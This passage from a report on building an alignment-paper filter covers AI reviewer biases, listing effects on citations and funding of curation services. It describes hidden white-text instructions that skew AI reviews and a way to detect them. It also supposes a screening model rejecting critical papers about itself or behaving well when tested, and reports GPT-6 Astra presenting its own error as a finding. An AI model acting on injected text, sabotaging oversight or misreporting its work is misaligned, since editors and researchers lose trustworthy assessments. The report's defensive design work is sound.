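Allen-Zhu and Xu make a more radical proposal, that authors and reviewers argue their cases to an AI arbitrator. Arbitrating is easier than reviewing because each side has to point out the weaknesses in the other's argument. The journal's organisers find this more promising for factual disputes than for disagreements about whether a paper matters.

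### Judging importance

The most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI-26 reviews was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other studies have found the same weakness in the scores that models give. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that reviews written entirely by a model gave ratings too similar to separate good papers from weak ones. People who used a model to help write their reviews were much less lenient towards weak papers.

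*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model, also overrated the weaker papers in a set of 1,441. Its reviews focused more on experiments and implementation, while human reviewers emphasised novelty and clarity. An alignment filter with the same focus would undervalue conceptual arguments, which may have no experiments.

Results from the Unjournal are more favourable. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers on the criteria that the Unjournal's paid evaluators used. According to the Alignment Journal's organisers, preliminary results cover five models and about 33 to 45 papers. The overall ratings of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other.

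The confidence intervals are wide. With 40 papers, a correlation of 0.4 between a model's ratings and human ratings would have a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.63. The human evaluations were also public, so the models may have seen them during training. Reinstein and colleagues plan to rule this out by using papers whose evaluations haven't yet appeared.

Even if the result holds up, it is a modest standard, because experts often disagree about how good a paper is. A filter also could not get seven independent opinions by running one model seven times, because the runs would share most of their errors.

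Tests on other research work also suggest caution, even with the newest models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the models as it would an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In an earlier round of the same tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that involve judgement (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch did not test models on reviewing papers, but a reviewing model that mistook an experimental error for a finding might recommend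 a paper because of its worst flaw.

Asking a model which of two papers is better may be more effective than asking it for scores. Reinstein and colleagues describe a system that compared papers this way and identified highly cited ones much better than ratings did. It also showed some bias towards established institutions.

### Famous names and machine-written papers

Models have other biases of this kind. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that they rated papers lower if they came from lower-ranked institutions and higher if they had senior authors. In a few cases the models overcompensated and favoured the disadvantaged group. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a study of economics papers in which models favoured men, well-known economists and authors from elite institutions.

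A program can easily remove authors' names and employers from a paper before the model reads it. This won't always hide who wrote the paper, because models can identify some authors from their writing and may have been trained on well-known papers.

It is less clear whether models favour machine-written papers. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to detect text that a model had helped to write. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model gave higher ratings than reviewers who didn't, by 0.25 points for papers written by people and 0.63 points for papers written with a model's help.

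The apparent favouritism towards papers written with a model's help disappeared once Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality. Reviews written with a model's help were more lenient towards all weak papers, and papers written with a model's help were more often weak.

That study mostly concerned people using models. *LLM-REVal* (2025) tested models reviewing by themselves and found that they scored machine-written papers higher than human-written ones. The researchers then showed people 15 pairs of papers in which the machine-written one had scored much higher. People preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. The sample is tiny, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps would exaggerate any disagreement.

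Using a more capable model may not remove the bias towards machine-written papers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. Using a model from another company may not be enough either, since the pattern in *LLM-REVal* persisted when the researchers changed the reviewing model. A filter's editors should therefore compare the share of machine-written papers among those the model passes with the share among those they choose themselves.

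### Hidden instructions

An author can add an instruction to a paper in white letters on a white background. People won't see it, but a program that extracts the text will pass it to the language model reviewing the paper. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* reports that general hidden instructions couldn't reshape a whole review, but instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form pushed ratings to extremes and suppressed mention of weaknesses.

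A program can catch hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the words from the image, and comparing them with the text in the file. Any words that appear only in the file are worth checking. The same method works for forum posts if the program takes its image from a web browser.

This defence is harder to apply to alignment papers because those about attacks often openly include malicious instructions as examples. A filter that rejected every paper containing one would lose much of that research, and even an example included in good faith might accidentally influence the model. An editor should therefore judge these papers personally.

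Authors can also learn what a model scores highly and write accordingly. Some respondents at AAAI-26 worried about this. No program can detect it reliably, which is another reason for people to read whatever the filter recommends.

### Papers that no person wrote

Mirror is a fully automated journal of AI interpretability from the Machine Institute. Language models carry out and write up all of its research on language models. According to the journal's statement of aims, quoted in The Living Library's *Mirror*, it is for human and AI readers. People have time only for the most important findings, but AI systems can absorb papers in vast numbers, so Mirror also welcomes minor and confirmatory results. It publishes on the open web so that its papers become training data for later AI researchers.

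A weekly digest would leave out nearly all such results, but someone about to build on a finding would want to know that another study had confirmed it. An alignment filter could label Mirror's results as machine-written and attach them to the earlier papers they support or contradict. It should reproduce a random sample before relying on them. A mistake in Mirror could mislead models that later train on it, including those that screen papers.

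Other groups are also automating alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If this kind of work becomes common, there will be many more papers to filter.

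Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests can measure, so a filter can check a paper on one of these problems by rerunning the tests. They contrast these problems with questions that are hard to supervise, where people may miss an automated researcher's errors. An editor who finds a paper on such a question convincing should still treat its claim as unproven.

### When the paper is about the model reading it

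A language model that screens alignment papers may also be the subject of some of them, which doesn't happen in most sciences. Suppose a filter uses Claude to screen a paper reporting that Claude hides its misbehaviour from monitors. Claude might underrate the paper for the same reasons that models overrate their own work, or because it learned in training to describe itself favourably. If the paper is right, Claude might also reject it deliberately.

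Neither the AAAI nor the ICLR trial tested for this effect, but a filter's organiser could check for the simpler kinds of bias by taking 200 recent papers critical of Claude and making copies that name a rival model instead. If Claude passed 120 of the originals and 150 of the copies, the name would be affecting its decisions. The organiser should run the same test on the rival model, with the names reversed.

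A model that was deliberately hiding something might recognise the test and behave well, so the filter needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. An editor should look at every rejected paper that is mainly about the screening model or other models from the same developer. Models may also refuse to read papers that contain dangerous requests, so the program should send every refusal to an editor instead of counting it as a rejection.

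### Dividing the work

A workable arrangement is for models to read everything and for people to read all the papers that the filter might recommend, plus a sample of those it rejects. With 4,000 candidates a year, it could run as follows:

1. Two models from different companies read every paper, without the authors' names. For each rejection, they quote the passage that justifies it.
2. A paper goes forward if either model passes it. Suppose that 1,200 do.
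3. Editors read all 1,200 and recommend 500.
4. Editors also read a blind random sample of 280 of the 2,800 rejected papers.

At 15 minutes a paper, the editors would need 370 hours a year, or about seven a week. They would need more time for refusals and for rejected papers about the screening models.

The organiser can estimate recall from the sample, as with a panel of experts. If five of the 280 sampled papers deserved a recommendation, recall would be about 91%, with a plausible range from 81% to 97%. If recall were too low, the organiser could make the models less strict, but the editors would then have more to read.

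The sample would be more informative if it included extra papers of the kinds that models tend to undervalue. The organiser might check 20% of rejected conceptual papers and 5% of other rejected papers. Each good paper found would then count as five missed papers if it was conceptual and 20 if it was not.

The organiser should also measure false alarms, which the AAAI-26 test left out. Biswas and colleagues designed their method to be repeatable on new papers. An alignment group could plant errors in copies of 100 alignment papers and have the models review the altered copies and the originals. Experts would then check every serious objection to an original, since some might be correct.

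The organiser needs to repeat these tests whenever a company replaces a model, because the new version may be stricter or miss different flaws. The test papers should be recent, and the editors' verdicts on them should stay private until the test is over. Otherwise the new model may have learned the verdicts in training.

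## How listing and promotion change what gets read

Whether people or language models choose the papers, the order in which a filter shows them can affect which ones succeed. A paper at the top of a popular digest gets readers it wouldn't otherwise have had, and some of them will cite it. A filter may therefore seem good at finding important papers partly because it promotes the ones it picks.

Scientists cited papers picked by Faculty Opinions members far more than other papers. That could be because the members recognised good work, because their recommendations brought it readers, or both. Comparing citation counts can't separate these effects. To do that, a researcher needs papers that became prominent, or were overlooked, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

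Research papers tend to gain citations when a major newspaper covers them. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) describe a newspaper strike during which journalists still chose papers and wrote about them, but the stories never reached readers. Those papers got no citation boost, so the extra citations in normal times came from the publicity, not the journalists' judgement. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (2021) reports that the boost from coverage was strongest in the first year but lasted ten years.

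Recent studies of AI papers mostly predict success without explaining it. *GitScholar* (2026) found that GitHub reactions in the first weeks after publication improved the precision of citation predictions by 12 percentage points. Those reactions may be a sign of a paper's quality, or they may themselves attract readers. *Paper Espresso* (2026) reports that the median paper in its collection had 13 upvotes and the top one had 664, and cites this gap in support of ranking papers by votes. But a site that lists popular papers first could produce the same gap among equally good papers, because early votes would bring more readers and then more votes.

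### First place in an economics email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. It used to list them by serial number, which staff assigned in sequence as they finished checking each paper, for instance for the authors' funding disclosures. The employee who compiled the list said no author had ever asked about the order.

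*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared papers listed in the same week's email. Being listed first brought a paper 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 52%. Papers listed last also got extra views and downloads, but no clear gain in citations.

Experts were influenced by a paper's position nearly as much as subscribers overall. First place raised views by 28% among subscribers with university addresses, compared with 34% among all subscribers in the same analysis. The advantage also seemed larger in emails with more than 20 papers. Feenberg and colleagues think busy subscribers skim, giving most of their attention to a few prominent positions. The NBER switched to random order in September 2015.

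### The race for the top of arXiv

arXiv announces each weekday's papers roughly in order of arrival. In the early 2000s, anyone who submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline in New York was likely to be near the top of the next day's list, where only the first two abstracts fitted on a screen. Astrophysicists took advantage of this. The ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside that half hour.

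Papers at the top of the listing were later cited more, but their authors might have been promoting their best work. To separate self-promotion from visibility, Haque and Ginsparg sorted 23,165 astrophysics papers by submission time. They treated papers submitted in the first ten minutes as self-promoted and those submitted after the first 30 as coming from authors indifferent to position, and left out those in between. On days with few submissions, an indifferent author's paper could reach the top by chance.

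The self-promoted papers had a median of 20 citations and those that were not self-promoted had 9, so authors were good judges of their own work. Papers that became prominent by accident also gained citations. The table shows how many more citations the median paper in first place received than the median paper lower down.

| Field | All papers in first place | Papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|
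| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% |

These percentages come from small numbers. In phenomenology, the accidental gain was from 7 citations to 12. Haque and Ginsparg also counted everyone who submitted a high-energy physics paper after the first 20 minutes as indifferent to its position in the list, so a few who aimed for the top but submitted slightly late may have inflated those figures.

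One day of prominence probably has a lasting effect on citations because it brings a paper early readers, a few of whom cite it, and those citations bring more readers. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers near the end of the high-energy physics lists gained almost as much as those near the beginning. The last paper on the NBER's list received extra attention in a similar way.

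### Two curators in machine learning

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied Aran Komatsuzaki and a user who posts as AK. Both regularly share new machine-learning preprints with large followings on X, formerly Twitter. They share half of these preprints within a day of their release on arXiv.

The researchers matched each shared paper with one that the curator hadn't shared. Both papers had to come from the same venue and year, with similar numbers of authors and similar citation records for the first and most prominent authors. From the papers that met these criteria, they chose the one closest in topic, as measured by embeddings of the titles and abstracts.

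Papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. Those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, rather than the "two to three times" reported in the abstract.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Weissburg and colleagues checked whether conference reviewers had given the shared papers higher scores and found no significant difference. But only 939 of the 7,222 pairs had scores, and reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality. They also didn't match papers by the authors' employers, so a famous laboratory's name could have attracted both the curator and the citations.

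A further analysis used the review scores to adjust for hidden differences between papers, which reduced the estimated effect of sharing but left it above zero. This adjustment assumes that the hidden differences affect review scores and citations equally. However, one difference the researchers list is hype, which probably affects citations more. The curators' true effect is therefore likely to be smaller than the raw ratios.

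### Trials on Twitter

Randomly choosing which papers to promote avoids this problem, but trials on Twitter have had conflicting results. Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, randomised 112 papers from thoracic surgery journals. One surgeon tweeted half of them, and 11 colleagues retweeted her posts to a combined audience of about 53,000. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

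Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial in the life sciences, reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven scientists, who had an average of 15,000 followers, each covered one journal. Every month, each scientist was randomly given one recent paper to tweet and four to leave as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and the controls 12.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

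The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the surgery result is unreliable. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, reported that he could find only 23 of the 56 tweeted papers on Twitter, and that the researchers hadn't named their source of citation data. He then rebuilt the dataset from an earlier publication and found 5.5 citations for tweeted papers and 4.9 for controls after a median of 2.4 years (*tweeting study yields no benefit*, The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020). His list also included 16 editorials and three reviews, which the researchers said they had excluded. Davis reports in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* that they replied in a letter that they stood by their data.

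Citations accumulate, so a lead of 2.4 should not shrink to 0.6 unless the other papers catch up. Davis's criticism is therefore hard to dismiss, although his list may not match the original exactly.

Small trials are also prone to exaggerated results. In a cardiology trial that randomised 694 papers, the tweeted ones received 12% more citations. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022), the trial had only a 15% chance of detecting a difference of one citation. Significant effects from trials with so little statistical power are usually overestimates. The cardiology journals also made the promoted papers free for 24 hours, which may have contributed to the extra citations.

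The newest trial followed papers for longer and found no benefit. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) tracked 177 neurosurgery papers for four and a half years after their journal tweeted half of them once. The tweeted papers averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, a difference that could again be due to chance. The confidence interval makes a gain of more than about 5% unlikely. But the tweeted papers' web pages had no more visitors than the others, so the trial shows only that a tweet doesn't produce citations when few people follow it to the paper.

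### Why a list may matter more than a tweet

The NBER and arXiv lists reached a large share of the people who would write the next papers in their fields. The tweets in Branch and colleagues' trial brought an average of 18 clicks each. About half the followers of accounts the size of those in the trial are members of the public, who rarely write papers.

The trial also can't rule out an effect as large as the NBER's. Working back from its p-value, the 95% interval for the change in Google Scholar citations runs from about −11% to +34%. In economics, Önder and colleagues (2023) estimated that being tweeted about at least once raises a paper's citations by 16% to 25%. They isolated the effect of tweets using the timing of columns on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. This method assumes that timing affects citations only through tweets, but a well-timed column may also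 get more readers on VoxEU itself.

A digest that most alignment researchers read would be more like the arXiv list than a tweet. Its organisers should assume that a place in it affects how widely a paper is read, and they should measure that effect.

### Measuring a filter's own effect

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the papers separately for each reader. Every paper then has the same chance of first place, and authors gain nothing by timing a submission or asking an editor for a better position. Some arXiv users objected to random order because self-promoted papers were better on average, so readers benefited from seeing them first. Instead of relying on self-promotion, a filter's editors can put an exceptional paper at the top under its own heading and shuffle the rest. VoxEU's *order effects reading and citing academic papers* also recommends either random order or an order deliberately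 chosen for some purpose.

Random order also makes clicks more informative, because each paper appears equally often in every place. For each click, the organiser should record the issue, the paper, its place and an anonymous code for the reader. Suppose 2,000 people open each issue's list of ten papers and click on 5% of those in first place and 4% of the others. That difference would be barely distinguishable from chance after one issue, but would show clearly after four. The organiser should first remove repeat visits and clicks by automated programs, as Haque and Ginsparg did with arXiv's downloads. Even then, a click shows only that a title or summary appealed to someone.

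Several editors should take turns choosing the papers, with weeks assigned at random. If interpretability papers make up 50% of the list when one editor chooses and 20% otherwise, that editor's taste is affecting the list more than the week's research is.

To measure how listing affects citations, the editors have to hold back some good papers. Each week they could agree on 12 papers that meet their standard, and a program would randomly remove two. The editors must settle the 12 before the draw, or they may be tempted to protect their favourites. They should also exempt urgent papers, such as a report of a dangerous flaw in a model in use.

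Suppose that two years later the featured papers average 15 citations, the held-back papers 12, and the rejected papers 6. Promotion accounts for the three-citation gap between featured and held-back papers, and the editors' selection accounts for the six-citation gap between held-back and rejected papers. Without the held-back group, the editors might have attributed the full nine-citation gap between featured and rejected papers to promotion.

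Other newsletters will feature some of the held-back papers. In the surgery trial, for example, the journal's own account tweeted at least one of the control papers. The comparison is still valid, but it measures what the filter adds to the publicity that papers get anyway.

Holding back two papers a week would give 104 held-back papers in a year, against 520 featured ones. If citations vary as much as they did in Branch and colleagues' trial, a year of draws would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in citations of about a third. Detecting a 27% increase, as at the NBER, would take about 18 months of draws, and detecting a 12% increase would take more than seven years. The organiser could get a quicker answer by asking a sample of researchers, a month after each issue, which of the 12 papers they had read.

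### A few curators in a small field

Weissburg and colleagues warn that relying on a few curators could narrow machine-learning research. Haque and Ginsparg similarly argue that although a shop or news site profits by sending everyone to the same popular items, a scholarly site that does so may harm authors and readers.

The danger is probably greater in alignment, because one digest could reach most of the field. New researchers choose topics partly from what they read, and their funders may too. Six of the roughly 800 outputs in Arb Research's review were about debate, so a digest with 520 places a year would feature about four debate papers if it picked evenly across topics. An editor who found debate unpromising could leave out all four without readers noticing. Fewer people would then start work on debate, and the next year's editors would have fewer debate papers to choose from.

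When members of a small field read the same paper in the same week, they can discuss it and are more likely to find its mistakes. Suppose each careful reader has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw. Twenty readers of the same paper would have an 88% chance of finding it. If they each read a different paper with one such flaw, they would find two of the 20 flaws on average, but any given flaw would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Shared attention is therefore most valuable for results that many researchers will build on or that a developer will use to judge whether a system is safe.

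A digest can show those papers to everyone and vary the rest by reader. Each week it could send everyone the same two papers, plus eight drawn at random for each reader from a pool of 16. Each paper in the pool would reach about half the readers, which is enough for a discussion, and two colleagues comparing lists would usually find papers that only one of them had seen.

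## Paying for a filter, and planning for its closure

If most alignment researchers relied on one digest, its closure would leave them without a shared way to find new papers. Popular services do close or change hands. Faculty Opinions has had four names and two owners since 2002, and Papers with Code disappeared within a few days in July 2025. Money was less of a factor in these changes than one might expect.

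### How Faculty Opinions changed hands

In *Change at Faculty of 1000* (Tracz, 2020), Vitek Tracz writes that his company usually built a service with its own money, showed that it could cover its costs, and then passed it to a larger organisation. The company followed this practice with F1000Research, its platform for publishing papers, which it passed to the publisher Taylor & Francis on 10 January 2020. The deal did not include the recommendation service, and Taylor & Francis confirmed that Tracz would keep it.

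The service, then called F1000Prime, became Faculty Opinions on 12 April 2020. F1000 (2020) told users that the old web address would redirect to the new one for a few months.

Libraries provided the subscription income, which therefore depended on the libraries' budgets. More than 200 institutions were using the service in May 2020, according to *Sciwheel and Faculty Opinions* (2020), a notice from UKSG, a British association of librarians and publishers. The University of Virginia Health Sciences Library announced in *Sciwheel Resources* (2022) on 11 February 2022 that it would drop Faculty Opinions at the end of March because its budget had fallen by almost 23%. Ten days later it found the money for one more year.

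In between, on 16 February, the health-data company H1 announced that it had bought Faculty Opinions. H1 sells information about doctors and researchers to drug companies, hospitals and insurers. UKSG's *Global Healthcare Data Leader H1 Acquires Faculty Opinions* (2022) promised H1's clients a new way to identify "key opinion leaders", the experts whose views influence their colleagues. Faculty Opinions had about 8,000 such experts.

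That gave H1 a reason to own the service even without charging readers. In May 2022 it made the recommendations free but kept a paid version with extra features for institutions (UKSG, 2022). It relaunched the service as H1 Connect in July 2023, according to Academia Sinica's *H1 Connect User Guide*. On 31 January 2024 it ended institutional subscriptions, and anyone can now read the recommendations with a free account. Neither the Virginia library's *Resource Update Faculty Opinions is Now H1 Connect* nor a similar notice from the Fred Hutch cancer centre gives a reason.

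The expert members kept writing evaluations through most of these changes. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses a November 2023 copy of the database, which contains 246,245 evaluations. Waltman and Costas had counted 132,844 by January 2013, so members wrote about 12,000 a year before then and about 10,500 a year afterwards. The 2026 study describes H1 Connect as a working service, but its data end two months before the subscriptions did, so they can't show how active members have been since.

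Readers have gained from the sale so far, because they now get for free what their libraries used to buy. But they are no longer the customers, and H1 has little reason to keep the service going if its clients lose interest in the experts. An alignment panel's records would hold similar information about who rates whose work highly, and AI companies that want to recruit researchers might pay for it. The organiser should tell members before they join whether anyone may sell information about them.

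### How Papers with Code ended

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018. The site was free, and *Sotabench* (Wan, 2019) reports that Atlas ML, a startup from the University of Cambridge, supported it. In December 2019, Papers with Code joined Facebook AI, part of the company now called Meta. The founders said they had joined "to further accelerate our growth", according to DevClass (2020).

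The move seemed to work at first. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reports that the site's code-sharing checklist became part of the submission process at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page by the competitor CodeSOTA, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July. On 26 July users found that the site's address redirected to the project's GitHub page and that the search function and leaderboards were gone. One user, cqsyf, wrote in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* that the team had given no notice or explanation. The address now leads to Hugging Face's page of trending papers.

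The closest thing to an inside account is from a Hacker News user, jeffreysmith (2026), who says he handled the acquisition for Facebook and then managed the team. He writes that the company abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot". He doesn't say why, and he may have his own view of who was to blame. Lack of money probably wasn't the reason, since Meta could easily have afforded to keep the site running.

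Much of the data survived because the founders had prepared for reuse long before the site closed. Papers with Code's *paperswithcode-data* (2019) offered five files for download, covering papers, links to code, evaluation tables, methods and datasets. The site regenerated them daily. Their CC BY-SA licence lets anyone republish the data if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.

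The download links pointed to the site's own server, so the files could have vanished with the site if nobody had saved them in time. The files in *pwc-archive/files* on Hugging Face are dated the end of July and belong to a public archive whose listed members are Christopher Akiki and Niels Rogge. *paperswithcode Archive*, also on Hugging Face, shows about 300,000 links between papers and code and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. Researchers can still look up old results, but the tables stopped growing until Rogge launched his new version at a different address.

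*It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent. Nvidia may prove a good owner, but the old site's redirect and the archive both depend on Hugging Face. Rogge says in the same Hacker News thread that he keeps the new site's backups in Hugging Face's storage too, so someone should put a copy elsewhere.

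### When the editors wore out

Distill was an online machine learning journal that published interactive articles, in which readers could change a diagram and see the result. Volunteers ran it alongside their research jobs. Distill (2018) reported that helping authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article and that its editors were badly overloaded, though the journal had published only 12 papers by then. It had also received 59 entries for a prize, some of them lecture series lasting many hours, and had no good process for judging them.

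Distill was doing very well by the usual measures. It had reached more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations. The editors planned to recruit more colleagues, make the review process more formal, and find less time-consuming ways to help authors.

These changes weren't enough. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which the editors said they might extend indefinitely. They described repeated burnout and blamed much of it on conflicting goals. An editor might spend weeks improving an article and then have to decide whether to reject it. Editors also wanted to publish their own work in the journal, but critics saw this as self-promotion, so the editors held back several articles they thought readers would value.

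The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had hoped that a formal journal would persuade universities to take unusual formats seriously. After four years they concluded that conservative institutions had not changed their minds, and that open-minded ones would value a good article wherever it appeared. They thought most authors would do better to publish on their own websites.

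An alignment filter that assesses papers without publishing them would avoid some of these conflicts. Its editors could post their own work wherever they liked and have others assess it. It should still keep mentoring separate from assessment, because an editor who has spent 50 hours improving a paper can't judge it impartially and will probably be too tired to take on the next one.

Distill closed in a more orderly way than Papers with Code. The editors explained their decision in detail, and the closure did not affect papers already under review. The text and diagrams carry a CC BY licence, so anyone can reuse them if they give credit, and the template is open source. The editors considered handing the journal to someone else but preferred to preserve its unusual character. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better.

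The original arxiv-sanity site depended on one person, Karpathy. By March 2022 its address redirected to his rewritten version, and a user asked on GitHub how to recover the papers he had saved. Karpathy replied on 24 March that he would work on exporting the old database in the next few days, according to a copy of the exchange on Lightrun. If he had offered the export before redirecting the site, the user would not have lost access to his list.

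The rewritten version is safer because its licence lets anyone run and modify the code. Karpathy last changed it in June 2023, but a copy has since run at another address. Its front page calls the project a "labor of love" that he developed in his spare time. Others can keep such a program running cheaply, but if arXiv changes how it supplies papers, only someone who understands the code can repair it.

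### Money, people and owners

The table sets out what ended or threatened services with different sources of support.

| Source of support | Example | What ended or threatened it |
|---|---|---|
| Library subscriptions | Faculty Opinions | Library budget cuts, then an owner with other customers |
| Corporate host | Papers with Code | The host lost interest |
| Government agency | PubMed Commons | Few people commented |
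| Shared public platform | Episciences | Fundraising fell far short of its target |
| Grants | Alignment Journal | Its main founding grant covered only the first year |
| Unpaid editors | Distill | Burnout and conflicting goals |
| Unpaid founder | arxiv-sanity | Depended on one person's spare time |

Funding usually ends with some warning, since grants and library licences have end dates. At the end of 2026, HathiTrust, which runs a large digital library, will stop funding its research centre, and the centre will close. Digital Humanities Now's *2026 HathiTrust Research Center Transition Guide* directs users to advice on what to do next. A filter can prepare for losing funding by keeping a reserve and finding several funders.

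Losing a key person can be just as damaging, and extra money may not help. Distill's editors were unpaid and had other jobs, so they needed fewer duties more than they needed pay. The organiser should track how many hours people work and how often they miss deadlines, because exhausted volunteers may not complain until they leave. When someone does leave, a second person who already knows the work helps more than a larger budget.

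A change of owner may come without warning, because companies negotiate sales in private. The new owner can close the service or use it for something else, even if it is well funded and fully staffed. Only rights granted in advance protect readers from this. Although Meta could close Papers with Code, it couldn't withdraw the licence on data that others had already copied.

An AI company hosting an alignment filter could easily pay for it and would have many suitable editors on staff, but it would also control a service that assesses research on its own models. Even if the company never interfered with a recommendation, it could neglect the filter after a change of strategy, as Meta apparently did. A company's donation to an independent non-profit carries less risk, provided the non-profit owns the filter's name, web address and data.

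### What 50 papers a month would cost

Suppose a filter covers 50 papers a month, or 600 a year. The cost depends mainly on how closely people read each paper.

The AAAI-26 system reviewed papers for less than $1 each, and the organisers of ODYSSEY put the cost of full review at about $850 a paper. A signed paragraph would cost $150 if a specialist paid $100 an hour took an hour and a half to read the paper and write about it. That is not generous, since ODYSSEY offered $100 for a reviewer abstract alone, from someone who had already read the paper.

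| Depth | Cost per paper | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine screening | $1 | $600 |
| Signed paragraph | $150 | $90,000 |
| Full review | $850 | $510,000 |

At the Alignment Journal's planned average of $3,000 a paper, full review would cost $1.8 million.

These figures leave out the cost of choosing the 600 papers. Having two models screen 4,000 candidates would cost up to $8,000, and the editors' 370 hours of reading would add $37,000 at the same hourly rate.

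They also leave out the organiser, who finds specialists, reminds them, pays them and deals with complaints. If a half-time organiser costs $60,000 a year, the cheapest option in the table rises from $600 to $60,600. Full review would need more staff. Peer Community In doesn't pay its reviewers but still spends €718 on each preprint it recommends. At that rate, 600 papers would add about €430,000.

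Reviewing papers at different depths gives better value than reviewing them all at the same depth. The filter could publish a signed paragraph on each of the 600 papers and commission full reviews of the two each month that other researchers or developers are most likely to rely on. Distill's editors suspected that review catches more errors when it focuses on important and controversial papers, and found that reviewers put in far more effort when they thought a paper mattered.

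| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Two models screen 4,000 candidates | $8,000 |
| Editors read for 370 hours | $37,000 |
| Specialists write 600 signed paragraphs | $90,000 |
| Full review of 24 papers | $20,400 |
| Half-time organiser | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$215,400** |

That is about $360 for each paper covered. It excludes software development, accounting and legal help, and the time that funders and applicants spend on grant proposals. Testing the panel's reliability by having a second specialist rate eight papers a week would add about $42,000 if each rating took an hour.

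A small group could spend much less by using volunteers, but it should still record their hours so that it knows how much money it would need to replace them. Unpaid editors and specialists in this plan would donate about 1,270 hours a year, not counting the full reviews.

### A procedure for continuity

The cheapest time to prepare for closure is before the first issue, when the organiser can still write the rules into every agreement.

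1. **Choose an open licence.** Writers should agree to publish their assessments under CC BY, and programmers should release their code under a licence that lets others run and modify it. An organiser who leaves this until the end would have to trace every past contributor.
2. **Export the data every month.** The export should include every paper the filter considered, along with the decisions, scores and published assessments. It should leave out the names of anyone who was promised anonymity. The organiser should deposit one copy with Zenodo and another with an unconnected organisation. Readers should be able to download their own saved papers at any time.
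3. **Use permanent identifiers.** Each assessment should have a DOI that leads to the copy in the repository. A DOI that leads to the filter's website stops working if the site moves and nobody updates the record.
4. **Train a second maintainer.** This person should have the passwords and access to the web address and bank account, and should produce every fourth issue without help. A deputy who has never done the job may discover missing instructions only in an emergency.
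5. **Name a successor in writing.** A university library or another non-profit could agree to keep the archive and web address, with the option of continuing the service. The agreement should forbid a sale without the editors' consent and require 90 days' public notice of any change of owner.
6. **Set a date when the service may end.** Every two years, the editors should have to vote to continue, and the filter should close if they don't. They can decide beforehand what would count against continuing, such as three late issues in a year, or a survey in which fewer than a third of readers had found a useful paper through the filter that they would otherwise have missed.

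The successor does not have to share the founders' taste. If the editors feel as protective as Distill's did, they can transfer only the archive and retire the name. Anyone could still use the data to start a new filter under a different name.

The review every two years also makes it easier for the people who do the work to stop, because each time they have to decide whether to continue. *The end of an era* (2026) announces the closure of the Journal Quality List, a collection of journal rankings that one academic had published without pay since 2000. The founder called stopping after 72 editions a difficult decision, and left the last edition online.

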